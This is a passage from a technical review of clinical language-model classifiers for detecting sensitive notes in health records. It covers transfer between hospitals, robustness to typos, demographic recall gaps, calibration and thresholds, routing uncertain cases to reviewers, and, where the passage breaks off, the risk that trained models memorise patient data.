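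*SHIELD* found that models recognised dates, phone numbers and identification numbers reliably across datasets, but did worst with the names of hospitals and places. Phone numbers have much the same format everywhere, whereas the names of one city's clinics rarely appear in training data from another. By the same reasoning, a classifier of sensitive notes should recognise "HIV positive" at a new hospital more reliably than the name of a local addiction service, though *SHIELD* did not test this.

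A model that does well at one new hospital may not do well at the next. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* trained logistic regression models for the same task at two large Boston hospitals and tested each at the other. The model from Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Mass General as models did in ordinary cross-validation, but the model from Mass General did significantly worse at Beth Israel Deaconess.

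### Adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital can reduce the loss by continuing an encoder's pretraining on its own unlabelled notes. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 194,467 reports from the two hospitals, excluding those they had labelled for the test. All eight encoders did better with this extra pretraining, and afterwards there was no significant difference between them. Plain BERT therefore did about as well as BioBERT or an encoder pretrained on four million radiology reports. For a hospital with many unlabelled notes, the choice of encoder may matter much less than this extra pretraining.

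The fall from 97.0% to 95.5% could be due to chance, since the second hospital's test set had only 283 reports. The result also does not show how well the encoders would do at a third hospital, because the second had supplied text for their pretraining. Llama 3.0 70B, given instructions and six examples but no fine-tuning, scored 97.1% at the first hospital and 94.0% at the second.

Adding labelled local cases can help too. *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) combined BioBERT with other clinical data to recognise kidney injury in patients with sepsis. Training on cases from a local hospital as well as MIMIC data slightly reduced performance on MIMIC patients but significantly improved it on local ones. That is a good result for a hospital that only needs the classifier to work on its own patients.

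Pretraining on text from many hospitals might reduce the need for local adaptation. Sounack and colleagues aimed for this variety with BioClinical ModernBERT, but almost all of its clinical text comes from one Boston hospital.

### The same fact in different words

Even within one hospital, clinicians record an overdose as "overdose", "OD", "overdsoe" or "took too many pills". *Behavioural testing* checks how a classifier handles such differences by editing its input and comparing the outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced a widely used version called CheckList. In its user study, developers with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those without it.

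Whether an edit to a note should change its label depends on the task, so a hospital has to write tests for its own task. For a classifier of alcohol use, "Pt reprots ETOH daily" should get the same label as the correctly spelled line, and "Pt denies ETOH" should get a different one. Under the Stanford confidentiality rules, which also protect denials, all three should get the same label.

Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, tested Alsentzer's clinical encoder with 16 kinds of edit. Seven kinds changed characters, for example by swapping two letters or replacing a word with a common misspelling. The other nine changed words, for example by expanding or introducing abbreviations, deleting a word, or adding or removing a negation. The table shows the score on unedited text and the average fall in score with up to one or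 up to four edits per example. Each task has its own measure.

| Task | Unedited | 1 character edit | 4 character edits | 1 word edit | 4 word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking details of clinical trials | 73.6 | −6.1 | −12.0 | −7.3 | −12.0 |
| Relations in hospital notes | 73.2 | −4.5 | −10.1 | −5.6 | −10.6 |
| MedNLI | 82.4 | −6.3 | −12.2 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Similarity of clinical sentences | 83.7 | −8.1 | −13.1 | −8.5 | −13.4 |

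A single edit typically lowered scores by more than the three or so points that pretraining on biomedical papers had added over plain BERT on clinical tasks. Misspellings cause errors partly because they produce combinations of tokens that were rare in the model's training data. In one example, the encoder correctly classified "severe abdominal pain" as contradicting "no apparent residual symptoms", but not when "severe" and "symptoms" were misspelled as "seveer" and "symtpoms".

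Most of these tests use single sentences or sentence pairs, in which every word matters. A long note may spell a misspelled word correctly elsewhere, so the results are most worrying for facts that a note mentions only once.

Edits that change the meaning are much harder to test. Moradi and colleagues had to check these examples by hand, correct the labels and discard unreadable text, so they used only 200 examples per dataset for each type of edit. Ten people with medical training judged a sample of word deletions, negations, reorderings and synonym replacements. By their judgment, only 30% kept the original meaning and 40% no longer made sense. One negated example also has a doubtful label. The premise reports mild aortic stenosis, and the edited statement denies "narrowing of the aorta". The encoder answered that neither follows from the other, and the researchers counted this as an error.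 But aortic stenosis usually means a narrowing of the valve, so a strict reader could defend that answer.

### Worst-case edits and ordinary errors

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, used a harsher test on BioBERT and three other encoders. A program identified the words that most influenced the model's answer and tried small changes to them until the answer became wrong. BioBERT's average score over five tasks fell from 87.4 to 66.5 with character edits and to 68.4 with word edits. The four encoders' scores fell most on the only sentence classification task, by an average of 25 points with character edits and 23 with word edits.

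These figures measure how badly a model can fail when someone searches for its weaknesses, so they greatly overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors. Some of the edits also changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the program replaced "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack, with "severe STEMI". The record supported the original diagnosis, but BioBERT no longer classified the edited statement as following from it, and the test counted this as an error. BioBERT's answer was reasonable, because "acute" in medicine means sudden, not severe.

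Moradi and Samwald then added edited examples to the training data (*adversarial training*). When these included both character and word edits, BioBERT's average score on edited text rose from 67.4 to 81.5. Its accuracy on unedited MedNLI examples also rose, from 85.6% to 89.2%, so training on edited text need not reduce accuracy on unedited text. However, the same programs produced the training and test edits, so the gain would probably be smaller for other kinds of error.

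A newer result appears to contradict the 2021 studies. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026) built a program that repairs errors from PDF text extraction, such as split words and wrong characters. They fine-tuned BioBERT to sort COVID-19 abstracts into prevention, treatment and epidemiology, then tested it on 103 abstracts raw, after repair, and after both repair and standardisation of medical terms. Its scores barely changed. They attribute this to BioBERT's use of word pieces and its pretraining on a large amount of noisy text.

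A test this small can rule out only a large effect. If the repairs had corrected the labels of five abstracts and made no others wrong, accuracy would have risen by almost five points, but the difference would still not have been significant in a standard paired test (p = 0.06). Hassan and colleagues also labelled the abstracts themselves, and all of the texts were papers. In their main experiment on 10,000 examples, artificial errors lowered a word-count model's macro F1 by only 0.8 points, so errors of this kind may have little effect on any classifier's performance on this task.

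The results may differ because some texts repeat key information more than others. An abstract about a treatment usually names the drug several times, so extraction errors are unlikely to damage every mention. A hospital note may mention an overdose only once, as "OD in 2019". Before relying on BioBERT's robustness, a hospital should test how the model handles misspellings, abbreviations and denials in the short passages that determine its own labels.

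### Edits to the description of the patient

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, used behavioural testing to examine how age, gender and ethnicity affect a model's predictions. They took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and changed only the words that described the patient. Three encoders, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and an extension of BioBERT called CORe, then predicted diagnoses and the risk of death in hospital.

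Changing the patient's ethnicity or gender in the notes had only a small effect on BioBERT's average predictions. The average predicted risk of death was 12.0% when the notes did not mention ethnicity and 11.6% when they described the patient as African American. The predicted risk was 12.1% for men, 11.9% for women and 11.7% for transgender patients, a group with only seven cases in the training data. But averages over thousands of notes can hide larger changes in individual notes. BioBERT and CORe also gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses when a note described the patient as African American, which could delay care if clinicians relied on these predictions.

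PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC on both tasks, by less than two points over BioBERT, but its diagnosis predictions were the most sensitive to mentions of gender and ethnicity.

A model can also be wrong to ignore a patient's description. Age is a risk factor for death, but BioBERT's predicted risk hardly changed with the patient's stated age until the note used the MIMIC marker for patients over 90. The models also gave a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, probably because they treat ages as separate words rather than points on a scale. Judging whether a prediction should change after an edit requires medical knowledge that the test doesn't provide.

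Models other than encoders can also be sensitive to such descriptions. In the 2026 HIV study, Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuned Flan-T5 models were more robust to racial and gender descriptors than the other LLMs they tested. A generally capable model may therefore still be influenced by irrelevant details about a patient.

### Gaps in recall between groups

Editing the word "female" to "male" does not show how well a classifier works for real women, whose notes may differ in many other ways. The most relevant measure for finding sensitive records is the *recall gap*, the difference in recall between two groups:

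gap = TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

where TP is the number of true cases that the classifier finds in a group and FN is the number it misses. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 sensitive notes about English speakers and 24 of 40 about Spanish speakers. Recall is 80% and 60%, so the gap is 20 points, but the overall recall of 74% hides it. With so few notes, the gap is also uncertain by about 17 points either way.

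In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured such gaps for an encoder that they pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. They kept its weights fixed and trained classifiers on its output for 57 tasks, most of which involved recognising conditions such as kidney failure or pneumonia. The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant gap in recall or specificity, and how many of those gaps favoured the named group.

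| Group | Recall gaps | In the group's favour | Specificity gaps | In the group's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 48 | 3 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 30 | 25 |

Across 57 tasks, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps, and more for ethnicity and insurance, where Zhang and colleagues compared each group with the group that differed from it most. The five recall gaps for Black patients are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The 33 for Medicare patients are far too many to be chance. Many of the ethnicity and insurance gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

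The classifiers had high recall but low specificity for Medicare patients, which suggests that they gave these patients higher scores. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who have more of the conditions in question, and the classifiers also used the patient's age. For Hispanic patients, the classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed more true cases. If a classifier of confidential notes behaved this way, more of these patients' private details would be released by mistake.

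The labels came from billing codes, so some apparent gaps may reflect differences in how completely staff coded each group's conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but did not try to separate such errors from the effects of unequal care or small samples. Gaps measured on one hospital's intensive care patients also may not apply elsewhere.

In the second experiment, which covered sensitive subjects directly, the encoder had to fill in the gender in sentences such as "[GEND] has a pmh of hiv", where "pmh" means past medical history. Each gendered word was scored as log(p / p₀), where p is its probability in that sentence and p₀ is its probability when the condition is also hidden. For HIV, the average score was 0.62 for male words and −1.25 for female words, so mentioning HIV made male words about 1.9 times as likely and female words about 0.3 times as likely. The direction matches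 the data, in which men were 65% of the patients with HIV-related terms in their discharge notes.

For mental illness, the encoder also favoured male words, although women were 52% of the patients concerned. It had significant gender differences for two of eight subjects before pretraining on clinical notes, and for seven afterwards. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports gender associations for mental disorders and sexually transmitted diseases in a clinical BERT model, some of which conflict with the medical literature. These results are a reason to measure recall for women and men separately, although neither shows that a classifier built on these encoders would miss more women with HIV.

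### Race in notes that do not mention it

Models can still predict a patient's race from clinical notes after words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted such words from nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York. They then trained models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black or White. The best model, which used only word counts, had an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

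Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease. Others may reflect differences in care or attitude. Words for bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. "Difficult" predicted a Black patient in Boston, and "demanding" did in New York. The team also fine-tuned SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers. In one case, adding "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a visiting mother changed SciBERT's prediction from Black to White.

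Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of patients from ten of the notes, and they were right 54% of the time. This comparison doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that models can detect race where human experts cannot. The team chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model did no better than chance on these notes either. The model's high AUROC also came from combining all of a patient's notes, while the physicians judged single notes. The experiment still shows that a reviewer is unlikely to notice when a classifier is relying on race.

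Adam and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether this affects a classifier's decisions. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and invented a treatment that half of each group needed. In the training data, they made Black patients less likely to receive it. A model trained on the notes without explicit mentions of race reproduced about a third of this gap. When the gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

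The same could happen with labels for sensitive notes. If clinicians had more often marked notes about drug use as confidential for White patients than for Black patients, a classifier trained on those marks could keep protecting the two groups unequally. The size of the effect would depend on the task, and the simulation used a word-count model and an invented decision.

### Whether debiasing works

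The most direct remedy is to remove information about group membership. Adam and colleagues deleted the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes, and the AUROC for predicting race fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. The deleted words included "asthma" and "sickle", so the deletion also removes medical information a classifier might need.

Zhang and colleagues tried *adversarial debiasing*. During pretraining, a second network learns to predict the patient's gender from the encoder's vectors, and an optimiser adjusts the encoder to make this prediction harder. The method left the classifiers' performance almost unchanged but did little to reduce the gaps between men and women. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. Another classifier, trained afterwards, could still extract information about the protected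 groups from the debiased vectors.

Making a classifier's output completely independent of gender could be harmful, because it would then have to flag the same share of men and women, a condition called *demographic parity*. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women have HIV mentioned in their notes. A perfect classifier would flag 2% of the men and 1% of the women. One that had to flag 1.5% of each would miss at least five men and wrongly flag at least five women. Equal recall does not require such errors and is closer to what patients need from a classifier that protects their records.

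Removing signs of the hospital, as in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, is easier to justify than removing signs of age or sex, because the hospital is seldom a medical reason for a different label, while age and sex often are. Van Aken and colleagues therefore argue that the characteristics a model may use should be chosen using medical knowledge, and propose involving clinicians in repeated rounds of training.

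Labelling more notes from the groups with low recall may help more than changing the encoder, particularly if the training data include few examples of how clinicians write about those patients. The hospital also needs enough test notes to tell whether recall differs between groups. Estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 sensitive notes from each group. If a fifth of notes are sensitive, as at Stanford, reviewers would have to read around 1,200 notes per group to find them.

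## Confidence scores, thresholds and human review

A hospital could use a classifier's scores to decide which notes to release, releasing those with very low scores, withholding those with very high scores, and having a person read the rest. This requires good calibration as well as a high AUROC, and a classifier with a high AUROC can still be badly calibrated. If a developer halved every score from a well-calibrated classifier, the notes would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but notes with an 80% chance of being sensitive would score 0.4.

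In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) found a gap of this kind when they fine-tuned Clinical ModernBERT to predict death in hospital from intensive care notes. The AUROC was 0.876, but the predicted risks were much too high. By their recalibration figures, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 19%, and a predicted risk of 80% to about 45%.

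They corrected the scores with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each score with the rate of positive cases among similar scores in separate validation data and never maps a higher score to a lower rate. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), improved from 0.105 to 0.072. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.873.

### Measuring calibration

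The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bands by confidence, meaning the score of the chosen label, and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of notes in band b, n is the total, acc_b is the share the classifier labels correctly and conf_b is the mean confidence. This is an invented example with 1,000 notes:

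| Confidence | Notes | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 60 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 | 70 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.074. The classifier is overconfident in every confidence band, so the ECE equals its mean confidence (89.9%) minus its accuracy (82.5%).

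When sensitive notes are rare, a classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores for the notes it flags are badly wrong. Suppose it clears 9,800 of 10,000 notes with 99% confidence, and 99% of those decisions are correct. It flags the other 200 with 90% confidence, but only half of those decisions are correct. The ECE is still only 0.008, so a hospital should check calibration separately for the flagged notes.

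ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bands, and the usual estimate can be substantially biased, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out. That paper relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, because a useless classifier can be well calibrated. If 22% of notes are sensitive, a program that gives every note a score of 0.22 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell sensitive notes from the others.

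The ECE values in the intensive care study are doubtful. The ECE fell only from 0.209 to 0.143 after correction, which would suggest that large errors remained. But the study's combined model, which also uses vital signs, has a similar ECE of 0.133, even though its predicted and actual death rates differ by only about one percentage point on average across three broad groups of patients. The Brier score is therefore better evidence that the correction worked.

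### Why fine-tuned encoders tend to be overconfident

Fine-tuning reduces the average of −log p, where p is the score of the correct label. In the invented line about daily drinking, the raw numbers 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 gave "current" a score of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. Doubling all three raises the score to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the predicted label.

An encoder with 110 million weights can learn to label every note in a small training set correctly. After that, larger raw output scores always reduce the training loss, because there are no wrong answers left for the loss to penalize. The classifier still makes errors on new notes, often with the same high confidence scores.

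*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes BERT-type models as moderately well calibrated without correction, because their training loss, −log p, is lowest on average when the scores match the true probabilities. Stopping training early and using more examples both help keep the scores realistic.

Measurements on text similar to the training text mostly support that description. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.072 for a fine-tuned PubMedBERT that classified 82.7% of sentences from medical abstracts correctly. The model was trained on about 176,000 examples, far more than most hospitals could label.

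Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, achieved better calibration with much less data. They pretrained small BERT models on about 25,000 scan reports from Oxford hospitals, then fine-tuned them to detect conclusions that contradict the findings. The models with six or more layers had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.027 to 0.033. A four-layer model had an ECE of 0.165 and was also much less accurate. The test reports came from the same hospitals, and a program had inserted the errors. Real mistakes may be less regular, so the ECEs would probably be higher in practice.

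### Temperature scaling and its limits

*Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence after training. The developer divides all the raw numbers by a single number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average −log p on labelled notes kept out of training. If T is 2, the scores for the drinking example change from 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07 to 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17. Changing T never changes the chosen label, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, the order of the notes by score doesn't change either, so the AUROC also stays the same.

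With two labels, temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it could not have corrected the intensive care classifier, for which a score of 0.5 meant a risk of 19%. *Platt scaling* can correct such an error because it adds a shift b to the rescaled raw number, p = σ(az + b). A classifier of rare sensitive notes may well need that shift, particularly if its developers trained it on an artificial mixture of half sensitive and half other notes.

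How well either correction works depends on the labelled notes used to make it, and a temperature fitted on one kind of text often does not suit another. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) tested this on two encoders that classify emotions. With a temperature fitted on text like their training data, their ECEs on other text were 0.10 and 0.12. Fitting the temperature on labelled examples of the new text lowered the average to about 0.06. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) found a similar gap for a version of PubMedBERT, whose ECE after temperature scaling was 0.058 on the tasks used in training and 0.175 on other tasks.

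The largest failure concerns mental health. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four general encoders to sort social media posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. They then tested them on posts from two other collections:

| Test posts | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training posts | 0.983–0.987 | 0.056–0.060 |
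| Reddit | 0.637–0.703 | 0.196–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 0.499–0.542 |

BERT labelled 46% of the tweets correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506, so if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence must have been about 97%. Some of this failure comes from the labels, because the Reddit and Twitter collections recorded emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions (anger became "stress", for example). Still, a user could not have told from the confidence scores that the classifier had stopped working.

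Temperature scaling on a tenth of the new posts cut the ECE by 88% but left the AUROC as poor as before. When Pall and Yadav instead used the same labelled posts, only 625 Reddit posts and 286 tweets, for further fine-tuning, the AUROC rose by 0.216 on average. A hospital whose classifier ranks its notes badly should therefore use its first labels for fine-tuning and set a few aside for calibration.

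Calibration also becomes harder to define when annotators disagree. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, took sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each and compared a temperature fitted to a single "correct" label per pair with one fitted to the spread of answers. On one set of pairs, the temperature fitted to the spread was more than twice as high, and it lowered BERT's Brier score against the human answers from 0.206 to 0.156.

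Stanford's physicians agreed only slightly better than chance on which notes contained confidential mental health content, so a classifier score near 0 or 1 for such a note implies more certainty than the physicians had. A hospital could have several reviewers label each calibration note and fit the temperature to all their labels, not just the majority label.

Calibration also cannot correct labels that are consistently wrong. In the Danish coding study, staff had often left out the codes for suicidal behaviour. A perfectly calibrated score would therefore be the probability that staff entered the code, which is lower than the probability that the patient was suicidal.

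### How the base rate changes what a flag means

The better Stanford classifier of teenagers' notes, described in *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content*, had a recall of 0.53 and a specificity of 0.91 on notes from 2022, 22% of which were confidential. The table shows what those two rates would give for 10,000 notes if 22% were confidential, and for 10,000 notes at a hospital where only 2% were.

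| | 22% sensitive | 2% sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive notes | 2,200 | 200 |
| Found | 1,166 | 106 |
| Missed | 1,034 | 94 |
| Harmless notes flagged | 702 | 882 |
| Precision | 62% | 11% |
| Share of unflagged notes that are sensitive | 12.7% | 1.0% |

The classifier misses the same share of sensitive notes in both hospitals, but at the second a reviewer would have to read roughly nine flagged notes to find one sensitive note. The real figures could differ further because recall and specificity may also change between hospitals.

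Calibrated scores go wrong for the same reason. If sensitive notes look alike at both hospitals and only their frequency differs, the correct adjustment is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). A calibrated score of 0.9 at the first hospital has odds of 9. The base odds fall from 0.22 / 0.78 to 0.02 / 0.98, so the odds for that note become 0.65 and its probability of being sensitive is only 39%. A hospital can make this adjustment without retraining, as long as it has labelled a random sample of its own notes to estimate the base rate.

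### Choosing a threshold

Many programs flag a note when its score is above 0.5, which is right only if a missed note and a false flag are equally bad. Let M be the cost of missing a sensitive note and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. For a note with probability p of being sensitive, clearing it has an expected cost of pM and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p is above

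t = F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold should be 1/21, or about 0.05. In the Danish results, the model found three times as many suicide-related cases at 0.05 as at 0.5.

The formula assumes calibrated scores. In the uncorrected intensive care scores, patients with an actual risk of 1/21 (about 0.05) scored about 0.16, so a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged many more patients than the costs justified.

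A hospital with badly calibrated scores can skip the formula and count errors at several thresholds on its own labelled notes. For example, lowering the Stanford classifier's threshold might raise recall to 0.90 and reduce specificity to 0.60 (these figures are invented but plausible). At a base rate of 22%, this would prevent 814 misses per 10,000 notes and add 2,418 false flags. The change would be worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false flag. At a base rate of 2%, it would prevent 74 misses and add 3,038 false flags, so a miss would have to be more than 41 times as bad.

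The harm from a false flag depends mainly on what happens next. If the flag sends the note to a reviewer, it takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. If it automatically hides the note from a patient who is entitled to see it, the harm is much greater, and the hospital may be breaking the rules against information blocking.

### Passing uncertain notes on

In *selective classification*, the model classifies only the cases where its confidence is high, and the rest go to a person or a stronger model. In the invented example of 1,000 notes, a reviewer could read the 300 notes with confidence below 0.9. A reviewer who made no mistakes would correct 105 of the 175 errors, lowering the error rate from 17.5% to 7%.

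The limits can also depend on how bad each error is compared with the effort of reading a note. Suppose that missing a sensitive note is 50 times as bad as having to read one, and wrongly withholding a harmless note is 5 times as bad. If p is the probability that a note is sensitive, releasing it unread is better than reading it when 50p < 1, which means p is below 0.02. Withholding it unread is better than reading it when 5(1 − p) < 1, which means p is above 0.8. A person should read everything in between. If reviewers disagreed as often as Stanford's, reading would be less valuable and this range would be narrower.

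Selective classification works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested this with encoders that included GatorTron and Clinical-Longformer. On their scale, 0 means abstaining on the least confident texts is no better than abstaining at random, and 1 is the best possible result. Ordinary softmax confidence scored 0.38 for predicting death from MIMIC-III notes and 0.40 for diagnoses in outpatient records.

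More complex measures of uncertainty did somewhat better. For example, *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, scored 0.49 on predicting death. On the outpatient records, the best method raised accuracy by 15% when the model abstained on 40% of cases.

The mental health results were much worse. With a Russian biomedical encoder, softmax confidence scored 0.53 on essays by people with and without depression, but 0.01 on social media posts about depression. On three anxiety datasets it scored 0.16, 0.02 and −0.29, so on the last, choosing texts for review at random would have worked better. These scores varied a lot between runs, and none of the texts were ordinary hospital notes. Even so, the results suggest that low confidence may not identify errors in psychiatric records as it does for other diagnoses.

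The second reader can also be an LLM. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, used BioBERT to detect drug side effects in sentences from published case reports, and Alsentzer's clinical model to classify treatment outcomes in MIMIC-IV summaries. Each encoder could pass cases to GPT-5-nano. One version sent it every case where the encoder's confidence was below 0.95. The other chose cases with a logistic regression that predicted the encoder's errors from the encoder's scores and text features such as length and certain key words.

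| Method | Side effects, F1 | Treatment outcomes, F1 | Outcomes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 | 100% |
| Confidence below 0.95 | 0.921 | 0.971 | 26.2% |
| Learned rule | 0.928 | 0.980 | 16.8% |

GPT-5-nano was much less accurate than BioBERT overall, but it improved the side-effect results because it found 95% of the side effects, compared with BioBERT's 88%. The learned rule passed only 7% of the sentences on to GPT-5-nano. But the total gain over BioBERT was about five of the 500 test sentences, and the learned rule beat the simple cut-off by about two, which could easily be chance.

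The gain on treatment outcomes is larger, about 11 of 279 cases. However, two other LLMs supplied those labels, and Kondadadi and Ortega kept only the cases where the two agreed. This removed about 16% of cases, probably including many of the hardest, and may have favoured an LLM as the second reader.

### Suicide-related records in Spain

The largest system of this kind searches for suicidal behaviour in BIFAP, a Spanish database with over 2 billion free-text records on 30 million patients. Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, in *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, built it because diagnosis codes miss much suicidal behaviour. It works in three stages:

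1. More than 70 search patterns select texts that may concern suicide.
2. XLM-RoBERTa, a general multilingual encoder, sorts each text into completed suicide, suicide attempt, suicidal ideation or not related.
3. If the encoder's confidence is below a set threshold, the text goes to Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open LLM, or to a person.

A larger Qwen model labelled the texts for training and testing, and experts reviewed 5,040 of them. The system reached an F1 of 0.968 for completed suicide and 0.931 for suicidal ideation, and deferred 9% of cases. These are good results, achieved without a biomedical encoder. However, they cover only texts that the search patterns had already selected, so the errors don't include patients who were missed because their doctors used unexpected words. The experts may also have accepted some of the LLM's labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

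If reviewers had to read 9% of 2 billion records, they would have 180 million texts. At one minute each, this would take 3 million hours, or a year's work for almost 1,900 people. The true number is probably much smaller, because the search patterns remove most records first. If 1% of the records passed the patterns, reviewers would have 1.8 million texts, which would take one person about 19 years to read. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues consider manual review at this scale unfeasible and propose further automatic checks, perhaps by a second LLM.

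The encoder's confidence scores were lowest for texts in the "not related" category. If most selected texts belong to this category, as seems likely with broad search patterns, the share passed to reviewers could exceed 9% in full use. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on texts unrelated to suicide.

### Errors the model is confident about

A reviewer who reads only uncertain notes misses the confident errors. In the invented example, 70 of the 175 errors have confidence above 0.9. Raising the cut-off for review would catch more of these errors, but the reviewer would have to read many more notes when most scores are close to 0 or 1, as they were for the Oxford scan reports, because few notes lie in the middle.

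Some errors get high confidence scores because the score cannot reflect their cause. BioBERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, so it can confidently miss an overdose mentioned later in the record. A drug-use classifier can also confidently label a denial of drug use as negative, even though the Stanford rules protect such denials.

In *Calibrating a Transformer-Based Model's Confidence on Community-Engaged Research Studies*, BERT sorted research studies into three classes. In one class, it was more confident in its wrong answers (a mean of 87%) than in its right ones (66%). This may be due to chance, because the percentages imply only three wrong answers in that class, and a combination of BioBERT and ClinicalBERT showed the normal pattern of higher confidence in right answers.

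Passing uncertain sentences to a second model still leaves errors. Kondadadi and Ortega report 36 errors in a system that passed BioBERT's uncertain sentences to GPT-5-nano. Both models were wrong in 19 cases, GPT-5-nano replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 11, and the system never passed on BioBERT's mistake in the other six. These counts are uncertain because the reported accuracy on the 500 test sentences implies only about 21 errors, but they suggest that the two models often get the same sentences wrong.

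Reviewers can also miss errors that the model made with high confidence, even in the notes they read. In the Stanford pilot, the software highlighted the most suspicious 5% of passages in each note, and a reviewer who relies on the highlighting may read the rest less carefully.

A hospital can find confident errors only by having people read a random sample of the notes that the classifier cleared. At Stanford's base rate, 300 cleared notes would include about 38 sensitive ones, so reviewers would notice the problem within a day or two. The same sample is much less informative when sensitive notes are rare. If reviewers find nothing sensitive in 300 cleared notes, the hospital can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% (3/300) of all cleared notes are sensitive. In the example with a 2% base rate, the classifier could still have missed up to about 90 of the 200 sensitive notes.

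## What a trained model can reveal about patients

The last premise is that a hospital can use or share a classifier without exposing the patients whose records were used to train it. Downloading BioBERT does not expose hospital records, because its developers pretrained it only on published abstracts and papers. Some of those papers describe individual patients, but anyone can already read them.

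Clinical encoders carry more risk because their developers pretrained them on patients' notes. Pretraining can cause *memorisation*, in which a model's weights retain details of particular training texts as well as general patterns. Fine-tuning can have the same effect, so a BioBERT classifier that a hospital fine-tunes on its own sensitive records may retain traces of them.

### Recovering conditions from patients' names

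Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model pretrained on notes that still contained names. The notes in MIMIC-III have placeholder tags in place of names, so the team replaced the tags with random names from US census data. Names appeared in the notes of 27,906 of the 46,520 patients. The team then pretrained BERT on the notes and tried to recover those patients' conditions from the model.

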